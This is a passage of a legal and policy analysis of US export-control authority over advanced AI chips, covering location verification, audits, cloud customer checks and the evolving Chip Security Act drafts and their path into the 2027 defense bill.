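The sample could be small. If smugglers had taken 10,000 of a million exported chips, or 1%, a random sample of 500 would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all (0.99^500). Random checks would also be harder to prepare for than a single announced visit. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

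For legal support, Grunewald and Aird cited section 743.2 of the EAR, an old rule that required reports after exports of some high-performance computers. The precedent is useful but not purely an agency creation, because Congress extended the 1996 requirement in a defense authorization act for 1998. BIS probably does not need similar help from Congress today, because ECRA already authorizes both reports and inspections, though not for chips that never leave the United States.

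Grunewald and Aird wanted Congress to raise BIS's budget by about $50 million, roughly a quarter of its $191 million total for 2023. They estimated that the register and inspections would cost $10 million to $12 million a year. An agency with all the legal authority it needs still can't carry out inspections without funding, so in that sense Congress had to act. Grunewald and Aird treated location tracking built into chips as a "more severe alternative" to reporting and left it to other researchers.

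They also thought BIS could require licenses for sales to countries through which smugglers might send chips to China. The license terms could require exporters to inspect the buyer's site, have staff in the United States approve the sale, and bind the buyer by contract to get BIS's permission before reselling. BIS acted on a similar view of its powers in its November 2026 rule. The five countries in that rule are Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all of which except Brazil were among the ten that Grunewald and Aird had named as likely routes.

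They guessed that smugglers had taken only hundreds of controlled chips into China in 2023, with a plausible range of 25 to 5,000. Less than two years later, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025). Smuggling on that scale makes it easier for BIS to show that location checks are necessary. It also shows the weakness of a register without those checks, since a smuggler who sets up a shell company will also file a false report.

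### Usage limits

Proposals for usage limits under existing law mostly tied them to exports. In January 2024, CNAS suggested that chipmakers could soon send exported chips firmware containing an early version of a "hardware operating license" linked to the export license. This was meant as an extra precaution for sales the government already planned to allow to places with a high risk of diversion. BIS could make it a condition of the export license. The RAND paper of the same month also dealt with an export exemption rather than a general mandate.

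CNAS's December paper described an adjustable limit on fast connections between chips. The exporter could change the limit after sale so that policy could keep up with new training methods, but doing so would be legally awkward. Suppose a Malaysian firm buys 1,000 chips that it may link in groups of 256, and a year later BIS wants to cut the groups to 64. If the export license reserved a power to change the cap, BIS would have a good argument that the firm had accepted the risk. Without that reserved power, BIS could try to revise the license, but the firm could object that it had paid for a more capable product. Any later license requirement might also not apply to the firm if it neither moved the chips nor changed their use.

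CNAS distinguished three kinds of buyer: those who would avoid cheating for fear of discovery, those who would spend heavily to cheat secretly, and those who did not care if anyone found out. Early firmware might be adequate for the cautious buyer but not for a state-backed one, and tamper-evident chips would help only where somebody could inspect them. These differences matter legally because BIS would struggle to call a usage limit necessary for sales to China if the buyers it feared most could remove the limit.

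Commerce withdrew a draft rule on linking chips in March 2026. The draft is consistent with CNAS's assumption that existing law would be sufficient, but it was unpublished and so establishes very little about the law.

### Duties on domestic sales

The case for legislation is strongest for domestic sales, where Bullock and colleagues also offered the most inventive alternative, based on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act. This law, usually called the Procurement Act, lets the President set policies for government purchasing. Courts have generally allowed him to add conditions to federal contracts if those conditions have a "reasonably close nexus" to the Act's purpose of economical and efficient procurement. The survey described this test as lenient.

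The government could add a condition to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs federal contracts. The regulation already contains similar clauses, including one that makes suppliers of refrigerators and air conditioners track ozone-depleting chemicals. Bullock and colleagues suggested that a clause for AI hardware could require contractors to track their purchases and sales of the relevant chips and report them to a government office.

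Such a clause could cover the data center in Texas if it sold computing to a federal agency, and the government might go further and require it to keep location verification running on all its chips. The clause would not cover the data center if it had only private customers. For that case, the survey suggested forbidding contractors from doing business with companies that refuse the conditions. A chipmaker that wanted federal contracts would then have to stop supplying a data center that would not comply. Bullock and colleagues called this approach novel and aggressive but thought it would probably survive in court.

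That looks optimistic for chips in private use. The government would have to explain how tracking them makes its own purchasing cheaper or more efficient, even though the aim is to stop smuggling. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a federal appeals court found that the Procurement Act probably did not let President Biden require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19. Conditions on federal grants are even harder to impose by executive order, because the Constitution gives the spending power to Congress.

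Egan and Heim discussed domestic regulation more briefly. They wanted the option of extending their customer-identification scheme to companies that sell AI hardware or train models on their own machines, and thought this would probably require a new executive order. But a new order could not cover an American company using its own chips in Texas without a statute to support it, and IEEPA generally would not provide that support. President Biden's AI order, issued within a week of their paper, relied on the DPA for its domestic reporting rules, which gave the government no control over the sale or design of chips.

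### Rules for cloud use

Egan and Heim modeled their cloud scheme on banks' checks on their customers. A provider would verify the identity and owners of any customer whose computing use crossed a high threshold, which they suggested initially setting at the amount of computing used to train the leading models of 2023. It would report high-risk customers to the government and cut off those who broke the rules. The provider already counts chip-hours for billing, so it could apply the threshold without reading the customer's data. It can also stop serving a customer at any time, whereas a chipmaker cannot recall an exported chip. For rented chips, the scheme could therefore achieve much of what an on-chip usage limit would.

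Heim and Egan thought Commerce could run the scheme under President Trump's January 2021 order on cloud customers, or under a new order if that one proved insufficient. Their legal judgment was sound for foreign customers, and Commerce soon proposed its cloud-customer rule on the same basis. But their later comment to the government, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, based the scheme on requirements in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later rescinded.

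The banking comparison suggests a reason to involve Congress. As Egan and Heim explain, banks' duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act and later amendments, and an established Treasury office enforces them. Banks largely ignored the reporting rules until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Customers also split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress made that a crime. AI developers could similarly divide a training project among several providers. Commerce could write rules against this under IEEPA, but they would last only as long as Presidents kept renewing the emergency.

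Opponents thought that even the foreign-customer rule went too far. Consumer Choice Center's *Commerce Comment Letter CCC on Required KYC for Cloud Customers* (2024) argued that providers would have to collect personal information from every customer to find out which ones were foreign, and that the proposal "far exceeds the bounds of agency authority". The practical point is fair, because American customers would have to prove that the rule did not apply to them. The legal conclusion is less convincing, since a seller can hardly obey a rule about foreign customers without asking who its customers are. The objection would be stronger if Commerce used the records to monitor Americans.

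Egan and Heim also recommended that Commerce amend the EAR to require providers to get a license before supplying large amounts of computing to companies on its blacklist, the Entity List. They presented this as a simple rule change, although BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. CNAS referred to a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, when it listed ways to restrict China's access to American cloud services in December 2024. BIS's November 2026 rule partly supports Egan and Heim's view that Commerce could act by rule, but it does not appear to cover rentals from data centers in the United States.

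Egan and Heim suggested legislation only for antitrust. To catch a customer who had split a project among them, providers would need to share information about their customers, and competitors who share such information may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance and said that Congress could provide protection if necessary. Bullock and colleagues suggested that the antitrust defense in section 708 of the DPA could cover cooperation among AI developers, so legislation may not be necessary.

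## What the Chip Security Act would add to existing powers

The Chip Security Act would require Commerce to use a power it probably already has over licensed exports, and would extend that requirement to exports that need no license. As first proposed, the bill would have required location verification in advanced AI chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has since approved a version that on-site audits could satisfy, so Commerce could carry it out without changing any chip. Neither version covers sales within the United States. As of December 5, 2026, the bill was not law, though congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defense bill.

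### How location verification became optional

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on May 8, 2025. The bill would give Commerce 180 days to require that covered chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer. It defines a chip security mechanism broadly, to include software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. The natural reading of "outfitted with" is that the mechanism has to be in the product or attached to it, so an inspector's visit would not qualify. Firmware that answered timed location checks would be enough.

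Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the companion bill, H.R. 3447, a week later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) has the same stated purpose, and a summary from his office lists the same main parts, including reports of diversion and a later round of technical requirements.

The wording began to loosen that summer. In a draft dated July 15, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), chips had to be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, and Commerce had a year to impose the requirement. The draft also listed mechanisms that would count:

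- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certifications by a company with US headquarters that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips
- timed replies to a trusted server, using secure software or firmware
- other methods that Commerce finds can establish a chip's location with significant confidence

An audit can secure a chip in this sense even if nothing is added to the chip. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), an August draft for the previous year's defense bill, kept the list and required only a mechanism that "permits" location verification.

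The Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own text on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0. The central requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), no longer mentions location. It calls for a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would choose among about four kinds of mechanism, including audits and timed replies. The text also no longer requires the mechanism to be in place "before" export, which suits audits because they can happen only after a chip has arrived.

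The choice would greatly affect how quickly a diversion could be detected. Suppose the Malaysian cloud firm receives 10,000 chips and sends 2,000 of them to China the day after an audit. If audits take place every six months, the loss may go unnoticed for nearly that long, whereas chips required to respond to a server every day would miss a check the next day. Rehman, who has no legal training, notes that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and a firm that expects an inspector can hide the evidence. Commerce could fix this by requiring unannounced visits, which nothing in the quoted text prevents.

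| | S. 1705 (May 2025) | House draft (July 2025) | House draft (August 2025) | Committee text (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Commerce must require | Chips "outfitted with" location verification | Chips "secured by" location verification, which can mean audits | A mechanism that "permits" location verification, which can mean audits | A mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion, which can mean audits |
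| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| Chips covered | 3A090, 4A090 and related entries | The same, but Commerce may limit them to data-center chips | As in July | Advanced AI chips |
| Reporting | License holders report diversion and tampering | The same | The same | Firms without a license must answer requests for information |
| Second stage | Assessment within one year, then any new features within two more | Assessment within two years, incentives, then any improvements within two more | As in July | Commerce reports to Congress on how well the mechanisms work |
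| New penalties | None | None | None | The Congressional Budget Office mentions none |

### The second stage and usage limits

S. 1705 also included a way to require usage limits. Within a year of enactment, Commerce and the Defense Department would have to study additional features, including ways to verify what work a chip is doing and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. A feature that slowed or disabled a smuggled chip would fit that description. If Commerce found such a feature appropriate, it would have to require it within two years of finishing the study. If the law were enacted this month, that deadline would fall at the end of 2029 at the latest, which allows about enough time to design a new chip.

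Huizenga's August draft removed both subjects from the list that Commerce had to study. It also stated that nothing in it required Commerce to mandate a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which makes a product work only in approved places. The draft did not require Commerce to mandate location verification built into hardware either. Chipmakers would get incentives, such as faster licensing, to adopt improvements, but another clause still required Commerce to make those improvements compulsory within two years.

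That protective clause limits only what the new law would require, so BIS could still use ECRA to make a cap on linking chips a condition of a particular export license. A chipmaker would certainly quote the clause as a sign that Congress disliked such features, but a statement that one law does not require something is weak evidence that another law forbids it.

The draft's exact wording deserves little weight. It gave Commerce two years to complete the assessment but only one year to report the results to Congress, and it still contained a bracketed query about which record exporters were supposed to help maintain.

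### The bill beside the powers Commerce already has

Much of the bill restates existing law. The comparison below uses S. 1705 and the 2025 House drafts.

| Provision | Power Commerce already has | What the bill would add |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanism for exports that need a license | License conditions under section 4813(a)(5)(A) | A duty and a deadline |
| Security mechanism for exports that need no license | A new export restriction that satisfies section 4811, or the disputed phrase "measures for compliance" | Explicit authority, as well as a duty |
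| Reports of diversion and tampering | Reporting conditions in licenses, and demands for information under section 4813(a)(8) | A standard duty for every license holder |
| Checks on where exported chips are and who owns them | Post-shipment verifications under section 4820(a)(7) | Very little |
| A record of chips and their users | Demands for information under section 4813(a)(8) | Explicit permission to keep one |
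| Later improvements to the mechanisms | New license conditions or rules | A study and a timetable |

The most important legal addition is that S. 1705 would reach exports that need no license. Its requirement would apply to a covered chip going to any foreign country, so BIS could require location verification for a sale to an independent company in Germany without first creating a license requirement. BIS also would not have to show that restricting the sale was necessary, as it must for an ordinary control under section 4811, because Congress would already have made that judgment.

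The reporting rule in S. 1705 is narrower than the security requirement. It applies to anyone who has received "a license or other authorization", and a company that shipped chips to Germany without needing a license could say that it had received neither. The committee text appears to close part of this gap. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips but need no license would have to give Commerce information on request.

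For licensed sales, the bill matters because it would require Commerce to act. Since November, BIS has been able to require location verification in every license for Malaysia, but nothing obliges it to, and a later administration could drop the condition. A statute would keep some kind of requirement in place until Congress changed it. Chip designers still wouldn't know which kind to expect, because under the committee text Commerce could require firmware one year and accept audits the next. A designer deciding whether to spend $200 million on tamper-resistant silicon needs to know that the government will keep requiring it, and only wording close to the original bill's would provide that assurance.

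S. 1705 also specifies no consequence if Commerce misses a deadline. The most likely remedy would be pressure from the committees that wrote the bill.

### Penalties and the risk of a separate law

S. 1705 and both House drafts add no penalties, and one objection to the bill is that it lacks them and adds little law. The lack of penalties matters less than it seems to, because Commerce would probably put the requirement in the EAR. Anyone who broke it would then face the fines, denial orders and prison terms that ECRA already provides. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected the committee text to work in roughly this way. It predicted that Commerce would deny more licenses and that a very small number of additional people and companies would face penalties under US export laws.

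The objection does point to a weakness in the drafting. Section 4819 of ECRA punishes violations of that Act and of rules issued under it, but S. 1705 is a separate law that does not amend ECRA. If Commerce issued its rule under the new law alone, an exporter could argue that neither ECRA's penalties nor its exemption from ordinary judicial review applied, and then ask a court to strike down the rule as badly reasoned. The bill is meant to strengthen Commerce's position, but it could give chipmakers better access to the courts than they have now. Commerce could reduce the risk by relying on both laws, and Congress could remove it by writing the requirement into ECRA itself.

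The first part of the objection, that the bill adds little to existing law, is right about Malaysia and China but wrong about Germany. It also applies more to the committee text than to S. 1705, because a company can arrange audits without changing its products and BIS can already send its own inspectors.

A lack of money may limit the bill more than a lack of penalties would. CBO estimated that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031. They would write rules, process applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Grunewald and Aird had estimated that a chip register with random inspections would cost $10 million to $12 million a year. CBO's estimate therefore leaves little room for BIS to run a large inspection program, and exporters would presumably have to arrange and pay for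 most audits. Congress would also have to appropriate the $12 million separately.

### What the bill leaves out

S. 1705 would not cover the data center in Texas, because it borrows ECRA's definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer, none of which includes a sale between American companies within the United States. The smuggling route through Texas would therefore stay open. Under the committee text, Commerce might be able to ask the seller for its records, because CBO says the duty to provide information covers companies involved in sales or transfers that need no license. Commerce would then get much the same information as it could under the DPA's reporting power, without relying on a law that is about to expire.

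The effect in Malaysia depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses. The cloud firm in the example has no US parent, so under the list in the 2025 drafts it could not simply certify that its chips were accounted for. It would need audits, timed replies or another approved method, while a certificate might be enough for an American-owned data center nearby. Chips that reached Malaysia before the requirement took effect would not need a mechanism until someone moved them or transferred them to a new user or use. Commerce could check where those chips were, but S. 1705 would not let it order their owner to install firmware.

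The bill adds almost nothing to BIS's leverage over the sale to China, since BIS can already refuse the license. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the same package, would matter more. It would stop sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Location verification would then be relevant only to weaker chips that the government still allowed China to buy.

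The Chip Security Act also does not regulate rentals, which location checks cannot detect. The AI Overwatch Act includes language on them. At least in the 2025 House drafts of the Chip Security Act, the requirement does not cover foundries unless they also design the chips they make.

### The arguments over smuggling and feasibility

Supporters of the bill mainly cite chip smuggling. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that if the United States was going to export advanced chips, it needed confidence that they would not reach the Chinese military. The advocacy group FDD Action urged members in its *Action Alert* (2026) to vote for the bill because it would make chip manufacturers adopt technical security measures. Few people now dispute that smuggling occurs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged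 at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

The evidence that supporters cite supports technical measures better than it supports the audits the House has since allowed. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. That might fool an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels, but a dummy server could not sign a reply with the private key of a chip that had gone to China. Audits can still work if inspectors are allowed to test the machines, and CSET's researchers rated physical inspections as sound. However, a law that accepts "periodic on-site audits" does not guarantee inspections of that quality.

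Sponsors also claim support from the White House. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government explore using location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Huizenga said the bill directly supported the plan, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said it would advance the plan by implementing location verification. The plan shows that the administration liked the idea, but it recommended only exploring the feature, not requiring it, and it gives Commerce no legal power. The committee text would also let Commerce comply without location verification.

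The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technology with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put anything in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

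Foster's account comes from one side of a private conversation, and he wants the bill to pass. Nvidia's public conduct is stronger evidence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had already deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. That makes it hard to argue that basic location software is infeasible, at least for the market leader, though smaller designers may need to do more work.

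The stronger part of the industry's objection is that such software is "untested". Nobody has shown publicly that it works on a large scale against owners determined to cheat. But that is a poor reason to oppose the committee text, which covers only techniques feasible on the day of enactment and accepts audits, an established and tested method.

### Whether the bill implies that Commerce lacks the power

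In the case of the Xinjiang mill, the D.C. Circuit rejected the kind of argument a chipmaker fighting a license condition today might make: that Congress would not need to consider this bill if Commerce could already impose the requirement. The bill's wording gives further reasons to reject it. Under the main provision of S. 1705, Commerce "shall require" a mechanism, and Congress uses those words to make an agency act, whether or not the agency could have acted already.

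Other provisions plainly duplicate existing powers. Huizenga's August draft would allow Commerce to issue a foreign-direct product rule for advanced chips, and it cites the section of the EAR that already contains BIS's foreign-direct product rules. S. 1705 would let Commerce verify the location of exported chips, which ECRA has allowed since 2018. Because the drafters included powers that Commerce was already using, no single grant is reliable evidence that they thought the power was missing.

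CBO's analysis also supports a broad reading of BIS's existing power to set license conditions. Because export license applications carry no presumption of approval, CBO did not count new license requirements, including chip security mechanisms, as federal mandates on private companies. A court would owe CBO's view no deference, however, because CBO was applying a law about the cost of legislation, not interpreting ECRA.

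If the bill failed, Commerce would probably lose little authority. The Supreme Court warned in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990) that a failure to legislate can have several equally plausible explanations. Congress might not pass this bill because members thought existing law was enough, disliked the bill's cost, or ran out of time. But the Court has sometimes considered what Congress declined to do. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it counted Congress's repeated refusal to create a similar program against the Environmental Protection Agency's claim to a sweeping new power. A chipmaker could use that reasoning to challenge an order to put features in every chip sold in the United States, since Congress has spent a year and a half on a bill that covers exports but not domestic sales.

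If Congress passed the committee text, Commerce could probably still require firmware even though the bill accepts audits, because the text lets Commerce choose the mechanism and includes timed replies among the options. The bill would then give Commerce explicit authority, which ECRA lacks, to require timed replies from exported chips.

### The bill in the 2027 defense act

Sponsors are now trying to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets defense policy. The House passed its version of the NDAA in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The same month, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described reports that senators would add three export-control bills to the Senate version: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch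 Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills to the defense authorization bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this his first signal of support. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Both chambers still have to pass the combined bill, and the President has to sign it. Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than half a century, so the prospects are good. But Congress dropped another chip-export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

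Negotiators had not released a final text by December 5, and how much the law adds will depend on the final wording. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". S. 1705 would come close to that. Faisal describes the measure under negotiation as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. That is closer to the committee text and would not necessarily require tagging.

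*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), filed in June, contains a third possibility. It begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms, which would start on the day of enactment and involve consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the public. If the final law delayed the requirement until such a study was complete, exporters could have well over a year before they had to act, and Commerce's existing power to set license conditions would remain the only quick way to get location verification into chips bound for Malaysia.
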